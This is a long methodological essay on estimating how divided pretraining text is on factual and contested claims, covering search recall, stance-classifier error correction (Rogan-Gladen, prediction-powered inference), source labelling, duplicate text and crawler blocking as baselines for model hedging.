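Suppose a keyword search finds 600 relevant documents, an embedding search finds 500, and 300 appear in both. The estimated total is 600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000. The keyword search has a recall of 60 per cent and the embedding search 50 per cent. Together they find 800 different documents, or 80 per cent of the estimated total.

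The formula assumes that the two searches find documents independently. In practice, both easily find a page that states the claim in plain words, and both may miss one that only implies it. If the corpus contained another 1,000 documents worded too indirectly for either search to find, the results would not change, and the estimate would still be 1,000 when the true total was 2,000. Recall therefore looks higher than it is when both searches miss the same documents. Two searches that work in different ways are better than two keyword lists, but they can still miss some of the same documents.

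A second method uses *seeded* test documents. The researcher collects documents on the claim from another source, confirms that they are in the corpus or adds them to it, and counts how many the search returns. Rangreji and colleagues similarly checked their search methods on medical papers that people had already judged for relevance to 50 questions. The estimate depends on which test documents the researcher picks. If they are well-known opinion pieces that state their position in the headline, the search will find a larger share of them than of ordinary forum posts. Test documents should therefore include obscure and indirect examples, in similar numbers for each side and each source type.

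The third method is to sample from the documents that the search did not return. A plain random sample would contain almost nothing relevant, so the researcher divides these documents into groups, or strata, and samples most heavily where missed documents are likely. For example, a search of 100 million documents might find 1,000 relevant ones. Another 100,000 documents, which the search did not return, contain a related word or fell just short of the similarity threshold. The researcher reads 2,000 of these and finds ten relevant ones, which suggests about 500 in the group. If the rest of the corpus contained no relevant documents, recall would be 1,000 out of 1,500, or 67 per cent.

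Suppose the researcher reads 5,000 of the remaining 99.9 million documents and finds nothing relevant. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000, which would mean 60,000 missed documents and a recall of about 2 per cent. Reading more documents lowers this limit only slowly. Widening the group of near misses is more efficient. Once test documents from many kinds of source almost always fall inside it, the researcher can reasonably assume that few relevant documents remain outside.

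A large random sample avoids shared blind spots, because chance decides which documents it contains. If the sample contains 100 relevant documents and the search found 60 of them, the search's recall is about 60 per cent, give or take 10 points. For a claim that appears in one document in 100,000, getting 100 relevant documents would take a sample of about 10 million.

### Recall that differs between sides

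A search with low recall can still give the right balance of opinion if it misses the same share of each side, even when a search with much higher recall gives the wrong balance. The table shows what three searches would find in a set of 1,000 supporting and 1,000 opposing documents.

| Recall, supporting | Recall, opposing | Supporting found | Opposing found | Net stance | Conflict probability |
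|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 20% | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 45% | 900 | 450 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The search in the last row finds more than three times as many documents as the one above it, yet it makes an even split look like two to one. The ratio of supporting to opposing documents found is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two recalls:

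found support / found oppose = (support / oppose) × (recall of support / recall of opposition).

Equal recalls cancel out, however low they are. Low recall leaves fewer documents, which makes the estimate less precise, but a larger corpus can make up for that. Unequal recall biases the estimate, and a larger corpus makes it more precise without removing the bias.

The error in the conflict probability is larger when one side is small. Suppose 900 documents support a claim and 100 oppose it, so the true conflict probability is 0.18. A search that finds 80 per cent of the supporting documents and 40 per cent of the opposing ones returns 720 and 40, which gives a conflict probability of 0.10. Anyone who used that figure as a baseline would expect too little hedging and might blame later training for hedging that the pretraining text could explain.

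A search can find neutral documents at a different rate from documents that take a side. If it misses many neutral documents, as a search for arguments probably would, the estimated conflict probability for the whole set will be too high, even when the two sides are in the right proportion.

Researchers can correct the counts by dividing each one by its estimated recall. In the example, 720 / 0.8 gives 900 and 40 / 0.4 gives 100. Each side needs a separate recall estimate, which has its own error. If the 40 per cent came from finding 20 of 50 test documents, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 54 per cent. Even if the other recall were exact, the corrected conflict probability could then lie between 0.14 and 0.24. This range is wide but includes the true value, whereas the uncorrected counts gave a wrong estimate.

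## Stance classifiers and how to correct their errors

Researchers usually use a model to label the stance of each document they collect, and its mistakes don't simply cancel out. Even a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time can make a claim look disputed when nearly every document supports it.

### What the tools receive and return

A *stance classifier* takes a text and a target, and returns a label such as "support", "oppose" or "neutral". It often has to infer a stance that the text doesn't state. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tweet whose writer says that abortion does not fit their philosophy. Its label is "against" legalising abortion, although the tweet doesn't mention the law.

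A stance classifier's target can be a topic or a full claim, and the choice can reverse the label. Yuan, Xi and Singh (2025), in *A Benchmark for Cross-Domain Argumentative Stance Classification on Social Media*, discuss an argument that nuclear weapons deter attacks. It favours the topic "nuclear weapon" but opposes the claim that all countries should give up such weapons. Counting disagreement about a claim therefore requires a classifier that takes the whole claim as input. A quick test is to reverse the claim and check whether the label reverses.

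A *natural language inference* model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two cannot both be true, and "neutral" otherwise. To label a corpus, a researcher uses each document as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The table shows what each tool should return for the passage "Nuclear weapons protect a country by deterring attacks."

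| Tool | Claim it receives with the passage | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Stance classifier | All countries should give up nuclear weapons | Oppose |
| Stance classifier | Countries should keep their nuclear weapons | Support |
| Natural language inference | All countries should give up nuclear weapons | Neutral |
| Natural language inference | Nuclear weapons make attacks less likely | Entailment |

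The passage does not strictly contradict the claim about giving up nuclear weapons, because someone could believe the weapons deter attacks and still want to abolish them. Natural language inference is therefore better suited to factual claims, and stance classification to proposals and opinions. In practice, the methods overlap. For example, the stance classifier in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a natural language inference model trained further on documents with stance labels.

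### Accuracy on unfamiliar topics

A classifier trained on a topic may have memorised which phrases go with which side. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues divided 42 controversial topics into six groups of seven. They trained the classifier on five groups, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until every group had been the test set. Of the documents, 738 supported a position, 740 opposed one and 420 were neutral.

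The classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.889. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and macro-F1 averages that score over the three labels. The classifier also correctly labelled 90.5 per cent of another 588 documents, which a language model had written to argue for one side. The macro-F1 appears to describe the main set, because those 588 documents include no neutral text.

These scores probably overstate how well the classifier would do on raw web pages. Its F1 was 0.973 for neutral documents but about 0.85 for both supporting and opposing documents, and most errors confused support with opposition. All the neutral documents came from Wikipedia, so the classifier may have recognised an encyclopedia's style instead of judging whether the text took a side. The researchers added encyclopedia-style paraphrases of the training documents, which should have made style a less useful clue,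 but the test still contained no neutral blog posts or news reports.

The test documents were also short. The human-written ones had a median length of 66 words. The classifier takes at most 256 tokens, so on a long web page it would process only the opening, which might describe a view the author later rejects.

The classifier labelled two documents as opposing electronic voting machines, although both supported the machines by attacking online voting. It detected the hostile tone but not its target, a mistake that would be common on the web.

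Neutral text causes a further problem because it is often much more common in a corpus than in a test set. In the mostly neutral topic from the earlier table, 50 documents support the claim, 50 oppose it and 900 are neutral. If a classifier mislabels 5 per cent of the neutral documents as supportive and labels every other document correctly, it will count 95 supporting documents and 50 opposing, giving a net stance of 0.31 instead of 0.

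Yuan and colleagues collected 30,961 arguments on 4,498 claims, but their benchmark also lacks the hardest neutral cases. For each claim, they used arguments about other, loosely related claims as neutral examples, such as a comment on moral education paired with a claim about student debt. A classifier can do well on these without being tested on a page that gives both sides of the dispute. They also cut arguments from debate websites to the first five sentences. Even on this simplified text, language models not trained on a source did substantially worse than models trained on it.

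### Why people disagree about the labels

These scores measure agreement with human labels, but people disagree about whether a passage supports a claim. *AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) studied this disagreement using 10,722 claims based on yes-or-no questions people had typed into a search engine. For each claim, annotators labelled Wikipedia passages as supporting, refuting or neutral. If either of the first two annotators labelled a passage as supporting or refuting, at least three more labelled it.

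Krippendorff's alpha for the passages was 0.488, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The table shows three of the disputed cases.

| Claim | What the passage says | Support | Neutral | Refute | Why annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You cannot have a skunk as a pet | Keeping skunks is legal in Britain | 1 | 1 | 5 | The claim does not say where |
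| Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK | They match British coins in size and weight, and some circulate in Britain | 1 | 4 | 2 | "Can" may mean "are able to" or "are legally allowed to" |
| It is rare to have six wisdom teeth | Most adults have four, but some have more | 3 | 2 | 0 | The passage makes the claim likely but does not state it |

The researchers examined 384 pairs of claims and passages for features like these. Vague words, missing details and conclusions that were only probable were most strongly linked to disagreement. Together with other features, such as length and negation, they accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in agreement.

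Carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause of the annotators' disagreements, because people who chose different labels had often relied on different sentences. On passages that divided the annotators, agreement about which sentences were evidence had an alpha of 0.565 among those who gave the same label, compared with 0.264 among all annotators of the same passage.

A single label per passage hides these differences. For passages where at least one annotator had reported doubt, it would match only about two thirds of the individual labels. Glockner and colleagues therefore train models to predict *soft labels*, the share of annotators who would choose each answer. Soft labels preserve more information, but averaging them over a corpus can produce disagreement that the documents don't contain. Suppose 1,000 pages carry the same ambiguous sentence, which half of annotators read as support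 and half as opposition. The average shares would give a conflict probability of 0.5, even though the pages all agree. Where possible, it is better to reword the claim to remove the ambiguity, for instance by adding "in Britain".

### A settled claim that looks disputed

Classifier errors distort the count most when one side is very small. Suppose 10,000 documents take a side on the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, and 200 of them (2 per cent) oppose it. A classifier finds 88 per cent of the opposing documents, so its recall on them, also called *sensitivity*, is 0.88. It mislabels 5 per cent of the supporting documents as opposing, so its specificity is 0.95.

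The classifier correctly labels 176 of the 200 opposing documents, but it also labels 490 of the 9,800 supporting documents as opposing. It therefore reports 666 opposing documents, or 6.7 per cent of the total. Nearly three quarters of these are supporting documents, and the errors raise the estimated conflict probability from 0.04 to 0.12.

A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, reverses the error:

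true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction gives (0.0666 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.88 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0166 / 0.83 = 0.02, the correct share. The numerator removes the false alarms the classifier would produce even if nobody opposed the claim, and the denominator allows for the opponents it misses.

With three labels, the same idea requires a table showing how often the classifier gives each label to documents of each true stance. Multiplying this table by the true shares gives the observed shares, so the researcher solves for the true shares.

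The formula is exact only if the error rates are exact, and a small error in the specificity changes the result a great deal. The table holds the observed share fixed at 6.66 per cent and the sensitivity at 0.88.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected opposing share | Conflict probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | −0.4% | Impossible value |
| 0.94 | 0.8% | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 2.0% | 0.04 |
| 0.96 | 3.2% | 0.06 |
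| 0.97 | 4.3% | 0.08 |

Sensitivity hardly matters in this case. Changing it to 0.78 or 0.98 moves the corrected share only to 2.3 or 1.8 per cent.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty. Their work concerns language models that mark other models' answers, but the statistics are the same. The variance of the corrected share is

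[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed share among n documents, θ is the corrected share, q₀ is the specificity and q₁ the sensitivity. The researcher estimated q₀ from m₀ hand-labelled supporting documents and q₁ from m₁ opposing ones.

With 100 hand-labelled documents on each side, the standard error in the smoking example is 2.6 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to about 7 per cent, which includes the uncorrected figure. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. With 1,000 supporting documents instead of 100, the interval narrows to between 0.3 and 3.7 per cent, which corresponds to a conflict probability between about 0.01 and 0.07. Most of the hand-labelling should therefore go to the larger side. In this example, a rule of thumb from Lee and colleagues gives about nine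 supporting documents for each opposing one.

Small samples can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendation systems, estimated the specificity for one catalogue from only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. That is reasonable, but a zero obtained this way doesn't show that nobody opposes the claim. In the smoking example, any observed share below 5 per cent would give a corrected share of zero or less.

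The same work calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling both the papers under review and the classifier's error rates, and applying the correction each time. A corpus study could resample web domains instead of papers, as Ceron and colleagues did for news pages.

Correcting a classifier's errors may leave too much uncertainty to draw a conclusion. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a difference of 0.113 in automatic scores between two experimental conditions. Correction reduced the difference to 0.032, with an interval from −0.146 to 0.197, so the researchers could not tell which condition scored higher.

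### Why published error rates are not enough

Researchers usually publish precision and recall, but the correction needs specificity. Precision cannot replace specificity because it depends on how common each stance is in the test set. In the smoking example, only 26 per cent of the documents labelled as opposing the claim actually oppose it. On a test set with equal numbers of supporting and opposing documents, the same classifier would have a precision of 95 per cent.

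To work out a classifier's specificity from its precision and recall, a researcher must also know what share of the test documents were opposing. Suppose a publication reports a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.88. If half the test documents were opposing, the specificity is 0.954, and the corrected share in the smoking example would be 2.4 per cent. If only a fifth were opposing, the specificity is 0.988, and the corrected share would be 6.3 per cent. Researchers could calculate the specificity directly if the publication included the full table of true and assigned labels.

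Even a correct specificity may not carry over to another topic. Supporters of some claims often quote their opponents to refute them, which makes their pages easier to misread than those of supporters who rarely mention the other side. If a second claim also has 2 per cent opposition, but the classifier's specificity on it is 0.90, the classifier would report 11.6 per cent. Correcting this with the specificity of 0.95 from the smoking example would give 7.9 per cent, nearly four times the true share.

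Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a classifier's error rates can vary greatly with the subject and with which model wrote the answers. Fiedler measured sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing. When Gemma 4 31B marked answers from two other models, this value was 0.64 and 0.67 on mathematics but only 0.18 and 0.53 on biology.

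Borrowed error rates are riskier when the score is low, because the correction formula divides by the score. An error of 0.05 in the specificity shifts the corrected share by about 6 percentage points if the score is 0.83, and by about 28 points if it is 0.18. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying one model's error rates to both models reversed the result, and the interval around the wrong answer made it look certain. In some of his simulations, borrowing error rates was worse than making no correction.

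Marking exam answers differs from labelling stance, so these differences may be larger or smaller for stance classifiers. But a researcher has no reason to assume that error rates are constant across topics, and average accuracy over 42 held-out topics cannot show whether they are. It is safest to measure error rates separately for each claim. If blogs and journal articles make up different shares of each side, the researcher should also check whether the classifier errs more often on one type of text than the other.

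### Correcting with a random hand-labelled subset

If a researcher has to label documents for each claim anyway, a simpler method can use them directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The researcher takes the share that the classifier reports for the whole collection, then adds the average difference between human and machine labels in a random subset:

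corrected share = machine share + (human share in subset − machine share in subset)

In the smoking example, suppose people label 500 random documents and find 10 that oppose the claim, while the classifier labels 33 of the same documents as opposing. The difference is 2.0 − 6.6 = −4.6 percentage points. Adding this difference to the machine share of 6.7 per cent gives about 2 per cent. The method requires no assumptions about how the classifier works and no estimates of its sensitivity or specificity.

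However, a poor classifier can make the estimate less precise than one based on the hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the machine labels' contribution by a number, λ, which is lower when those labels are less informative. The next table compares the methods using variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It assumes 10,000 documents with machine labels, another 500 random documents with both machine and hand labels, and the same classifier throughout.

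| Method | Margin of error, 2% opposition | Margin of error, 50% opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hand labels alone | ±1.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±2.4 points | ±3.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.0 points | ±2.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.1 points | ±2.6 points |

The classifier narrows the margin by about 40 per cent for an evenly divided claim, but it adds almost nothing to the 500 hand labels for a settled claim, where two of the methods make the estimate worse. The margins for 2 per cent opposition are rough because they depend on only about ten opposing documents. Still, if a small hand-labelled sample suggests that almost everyone agrees, labelling more documents by hand may be more useful than improving the correction. Lee and colleagues similarly found that none of the seven language models they tested on one benchmark was accurate enough for corrected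 machine labels to beat human labels alone.

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples, but their proof requires the hand-labelled documents to be a random sample of the corpus. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when the hand-labelled documents contain a different mix of stances from the full corpus.

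The difference can be large. If the hand-labelled set contained equal numbers of supporting and opposing documents, the classifier would label 46.5 per cent of it as opposing, which is 3.5 points too few. Prediction-powered inference would add those 3.5 points to the estimate for smoking, raising it from 6.7 to 10.2 per cent, further from the true figure of 2 per cent. Rogan-Gladen would still give 2 per cent. Researchers who can label a random subset of their own search results should probably use PPI++. Those who have to reuse labels from a balanced test set need Rogan-Gladen, and must assume that the classifier's error rates are the same in both collections.

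*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduces design-based supervised learning, which lets researchers give some documents a higher chance of being hand-labelled than others. They set each document's chance in advance and weight each correction by 1 divided by that chance.

In the smoking example, researchers might label 300 of the 666 documents that the classifier called opposing and 200 of the other 9,334. Each labeled document in the first group would then stand for about two documents, and each in the second for about 47. Most of the labels would go to the group where false alarms are common, while the rest would check for opposing documents that the classifier missed. However, finding one opposing document among the 200 would add about 47 to the estimated total of opposing documents.

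The method is meant for regressions, which relate the stance of documents to other variables. A researcher could use it to test whether opposition is more common in blogs than in newspapers after allowing for the year of publication. In tests on 18 classification tasks with labels from language models, it had low bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

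All these correction methods treat the hand labels as correct, so none of them can detect annotators' mistakes. In the smoking example, if annotators wrongly mark 1 per cent of the supporting documents as opposing, the share labelled as opposing will be 3 per cent instead of 2.

### Errors that the classifier and the tested model share

A language model used as a classifier may make the same mistakes as the model being tested, because both were trained on similar text. Suppose 450 documents support a claim, 450 oppose it and 100 are neutral, but many of the supporting documents use wording that language models treat as plain description. If the classifier labels 300 of the supporting documents neutral, the net stance falls from 0 to −0.5. The tested model might also treat this wording as neutral and use it to describe the subject. The count and the model's answers would then share a bias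 that an independent reader would not find in the documents.

A classifier may also mislabel supporting and opposing documents as neutral. If it did this to half of each, the conflict probability would stay at 0.5 among documents labelled as taking a side, but it would fall from 0.405 to 0.10 for the whole set, and the baseline for hedging would be too low. Chen and colleagues remark in passing that language models give unusually uniform judgements and avoid extreme categories, which makes such errors plausible, but their study did not test stance labels. If models do tend to judge alike, agreement between several of them is weak evidence that a label is right.

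*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* tested for one form of shared error. The language model that judged the recommendations came from the same company as one of the four models that produced them. Its average error was almost the same for the model from its own company (−0.041) as for the other three (−0.039), so there was no sign of favouritism. A corpus study could run a similar check by labelling the documents with classifiers from several developers. If each tested model matched the counts from its own developer's classifier best, shared error would be a likely explanation.

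Human labels can correct shared errors, but only if the annotators work independently of the machine. In the recommendation audit, the labelling form showed annotators the judge's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced the labels. Yang and colleagues likewise used a model to rate their chatbots' answers, then checked its ratings against labels that another model had filled in and an author had reviewed. Annotators should see only the claim and the document. They should also come from both sides of the dispute, because a group with one outlook may, like the classifier, mistake a partisan phrase for a neutral one.

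## The case that dispute in text is the wrong yardstick: sources, copies and evidence

Even if a researcher found every document on a claim and labelled each one correctly, the count would measure only how much people argue about the claim in writing, not how strong the evidence for it is. On the third view, a model should hedge according to the evidence, so even a perfect count would be the wrong baseline.

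### Dispute and evidence

The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Little disputed | Loudly disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong evidence** | Smoking causes lung cancer | Human activity has warmed the climate |
| **Weak evidence** | Flossing reduces gum inflammation | Social media harms teenagers' health |

The rows follow published assessments, while the columns are a judgement about public debate, not corpus counts. The US Surgeon General's 2004 report, *The Health Consequences of Smoking*, judged the evidence sufficient to infer that smoking causes lung cancer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment called the human influence on warming "unequivocal". By contrast, Worthington and colleagues' 2019 Cochrane review found only low-certainty evidence that flossing reduces gum inflammation. The US National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024)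 concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population.

A model that hedged in proportion to dispute would be cautious about climate change and confident about flossing, though the evidence justifies the reverse. On smoking and social media, hedging by dispute and hedging by evidence give the same result, so a study that tested only claims like those couldn't show which one a model follows.

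Dispute can also change while the evidence stays the same. In August 2016, the Associated Press reported that the evidence for flossing was weak, and other outlets covered the story. A corpus collected afterwards would probably contain more doubt about flossing than an earlier one, even though the trials had not changed.

The amount of writing on each side depends on who has a reason to write and the means to publish. Scientists rarely write articles to defend claims that none of their colleagues doubt, but a company may pay for a great deal of text to protect a product. Tobacco companies publicly denied for decades that smoking causes lung cancer, so a count of documents from the 1960s could have shown a lot of dispute over a well-supported claim.

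A count also weights every document equally. A report of a trial with 10,000 participants adds one to the total, and so does a forum post that misstates the trial's result. A systematic review, which collects the studies on a question and rates their quality, would exclude the post.

This is a strong argument, but it doesn't cover every claim. "Abortion should be legal in the first twelve weeks" is partly a judgement about values, so no review can settle it by rating evidence. Many factual claims have never been reviewed. The argument is also more about whether a hedge is justified than about what caused it. If the pretraining text is divided on climate change and the model hedges, the text may well be the cause, even though the evidence doesn't justify the hedge.

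### Counting each source type separately

A defender of corpus counts can reply that some kinds of source follow the evidence more closely than others, so counting each kind separately can partly distinguish dispute from weak evidence. The next table shows two invented claims, each with 1,000 documents that take a side.

| Source type | Claim A, support–oppose | Claim A, conflict probability | Claim B, support–oppose | Claim B, conflict probability |
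|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 97–3 | 0.06 | 55–45 | 0.50 |
| News reports | 170–30 | 0.26 | 190–10 | 0.10 |
| Forum posts | 350–350 | 0.50 | 690–10 | 0.03 |
| All documents | 617–383 | 0.47 | 935–65 | 0.12 |

Claim A looks about four times as divided as claim B in the corpus as a whole, but in the journals claim B is more than eight times as divided as claim A. Forum posts make up 70 per cent of the documents, so they largely determine the overall figure. If a model hedged on claim A, a researcher with separate counts for each source could say that the hedge matched the forums but not the journals.

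However, journals can agree on a claim that has little good evidence behind it. Dental journals may recommend flossing almost unanimously while relying on the same few weak trials. Journals also tend to publish positive results more readily than negative ones, and a specialist journal may attract only authors who already believe in a treatment. Separate counts can therefore identify settled claims that the public disputes, like the one about climate change, but they will often miss weak claims that nobody disputes. To find those, someone has to assess the studies. Expert surveys are another possible baseline, but they have problems too.

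### Labelling by web domain

The easiest way to assign a source type is by web domain, such as nytimes.com. A researcher labels each domain once and applies the label to all its pages. This requires a record of where each page came from, and Elazar and colleagues could analyse domains in only five of their ten corpora. There are also too many domains to label them all by hand. C4 draws on 15.7 million, and half of them supply fewer than 1,000 tokens each, or roughly four pages of median length.

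Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, used domains to find *state media*, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They took a database of such outlets, had a language model suggest their web addresses, and checked every address by hand, which left 1,183 addresses in 173 countries. They extracted the matching pages from FineWeb, an English corpus built from Common Crawl, and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages. After dropping countries and languages with few pages, they had 118 million articles.

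Labels can go out of date. In 2025, the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which includes Voice of America, from independent to state-controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, so 58.3 per cent of the English pages from US state media count as state-controlled, whereas none would have under the 2024 labels.

Text also spreads beyond the site that first published it. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They found long passages matching these articles in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. A researcher who labelled CulturaX by domain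 would miss most of this text or count it as ordinary web writing.

Comparing the two studies suggests that domain labels can miss a lot of state media text. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb-2 by web address and found that only 0.2 per cent of its Chinese pages came from state media, about an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The comparison is rough because the corpora and definitions differ, but a gap of that size is plausible if only 12 per cent of the copies appear on recognisable sites.

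### Labelling by document type

A classifier can instead use each page's text to label it as a news report, a journal article, a blog post or a forum thread. This works for The Pile, which has no web addresses, and for small sites that nobody has labelled. It can also separate a newspaper's reports from its opinion columns, which share a domain.

But the classifier sorts pages by their appearance, and a company's press release may look like a news report, or a journal that publishes anything for a fee may look like one that reviews its articles carefully. As with stance labels, errors matter most for small categories. If the classifier mistook 5 per cent of the 700 forum posts on claim A for journal articles, and those posts split evenly, the journals would appear to contain about 115 supporting and 20 opposing articles. Their conflict probability would rise from 0.06 to 0.25.

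*SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2025) gives reasons for caution about having a classifier judge reliability as well as type. It surveyed 248 publications on detecting misinformation automatically. Of those that reported performance, about 70 per cent claimed more than 80 per cent accuracy on at least one task. But the methods often detected stand-ins for misleading content, and they worked poorly on material unlike their training data. For example, a classifier that associates emotional language with falsehood would rate an angry post that is correct below a calm one that is false.

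### Labelling by credibility list

A third option is to look up each domain in a published list of credibility ratings. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *CRED-1*, merged two open lists into one of 2,672 domains:

| Category | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 1,335 | 50.0% |
| Unreliable | 589 | 22.0% |
| Fake | 493 | 18.4% |
| Conspiracy | 153 | 5.7% |
| Satire | 94 | 3.5% |
| Reliable | 8 | 0.3% |

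Even if all these domains appeared in C4, the list would cover only about one in 5,900 C4 domains. Its share of the text would be higher if the listed sites were large, but only 704 of them are among the million most popular sites. The list is mostly in English and inherits any mistakes in the two lists it was built from.

CRED-1 is also a list of problem sites, so Loth and colleagues warn that a domain missing from it should be treated as unknown, not reliable. A researcher can use the list to set aside some doubtful sources, but not to identify trustworthy ones. Half the entries are rated "mixed", so the list often gives little help even for the sites it covers.

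The two original lists used different labels, so the researchers mapped them to common categories. They put "junk science" and "clickbait" under "unreliable", and "political" and "state" under "mixed". Where the lists disagreed about a site, the researchers kept the lower rating. Each site also has a score from 0 to 1, which rises slightly with the site's popularity and age. The researchers found that age is a poor guide, since the median site on the list is 14 years old. For a study of disagreement, the categories are easier to interpret than the score.

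Credibility ratings can make an argument circular. If raters mark a site down because it denies that vaccines are safe, removing low-rated sites will make the remaining sites look more united on vaccines. Their agreement would partly reflect how the raters built the list. Ratings based on other subjects would avoid this problem, but published lists rarely let a researcher separate ratings by subject.

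### Copies that look like many sources

Copies can make one assertion look like many, whatever the source type. Newspapers print the same agency report, one site mirrors another, and templates generate thousands of pages that differ only in a name or number.

Elazar and colleagues found exact duplicates by converting each document's text into a short code and looking for repeated codes. In The Pile, 138.7 million of the 210.6 million documents, or 66 per cent, had at least one exact copy. These formed 64.6 million groups of identical documents, so the corpus contains about 136.5 million different texts. The developers made many of the copies deliberately, repeating sources they considered good, up to three times for Wikipedia.

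C4's developers removed its exact duplicates, but near-copies remain, such as pages from a telephone directory site that are identical except for the number. Changing a single character gives a document a different code, so this method would treat two newspapers' versions of an agency report as unrelated if one had altered the headline. Waight and colleagues' approach suits such cases better because, according to their companion website, it compared documents by shared five-word sequences.

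The duplicate rate for a whole corpus is a poor guide to how often any particular claim is copied. In the web corpus OSCAR, 38 per cent of documents are duplicates, but the most common one, with 1.8 million copies, is a forum login notice. Researchers need to look for copies among the documents that take a side.

Counting each group of copies as one document can make a claim look more or less disputed, as the following table shows. For claim C, 300 of the 400 opposing documents are copies of three articles, and 100 of the 600 supporting documents are copies of one press release. For claim D, 900 of the 950 supporting documents are copies of a single agency report.

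| | Support | Oppose | Opposing share | Conflict probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim C, every document | 600 | 400 | 40% | 0.48 |
| Claim C, copies grouped | 501 | 103 | 17% | 0.28 |
| Claim D, every document | 950 | 50 | 5% | 0.095 |
| Claim D, copies grouped | 51 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 |

Claim C seemed almost evenly disputed because the writing of a few opponents had circulated widely, while Claim D seemed settled because many outlets had printed the same report.

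The researcher should label each document's stance before grouping documents that share text. A page that quotes a long passage to rebut it shares most of its words with the original, so grouping the two would remove the rebuttal from the count. Grouping can also undercount a view when hundreds of people post the same slogan, because each may hold that view independently.

Sources can also depend on one another without copying whole passages. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* examined how quotations spread among Russian outlets. When another outlet used a quotation after state-controlled media had, the state media's use was the cause in an estimated 24.2 per cent of cases on average. The figure for Radio Echo Moscow, the study's example of an independent outlet, was 24.7 per cent. Grouping copies would count these articles separately and so overestimate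 the number of independent sources.

Grouping, like independence weights, suits a count of sources, not a measure of what a model was trained on. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl of the web but not between crawls. Removing them across all crawls would cut the 118 million articles in Li and colleagues' state media dataset to 58 million. The researchers kept the larger number because they were studying what goes into training data. Someone counting the different articles governments had published would need the smaller one.

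### Websites that block crawlers

The mix of sources in web corpora also changes over time, partly because website owners can opt out of collection by listing the crawlers that may not visit in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but in 2025 tests, the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed these instructions.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files from 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. The table shows how many blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data.

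| Outlets | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

Blocking on this pattern could make a subject look more divided even if nobody changed their mind. For example, neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning outlets might each publish 1,000 pages on a claim, with the left-leaning pages supporting it, the right-leaning pages opposing it and the neutral pages taking no side. Removing every blocked page would leave 420 neutral, 804 supporting and 959 opposing pages. The conflict probability for the whole set would rise from 0.22 to 0.32, but it would barely change among pages that take a side.

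The effect on open corpora is probably smaller, because they rely on Common Crawl's crawler, which slightly fewer sites block. Pages collected before a site began blocking also remain in older crawls. In FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20 per cent of the text collected before 2024 came from domains that now block Common Crawl.

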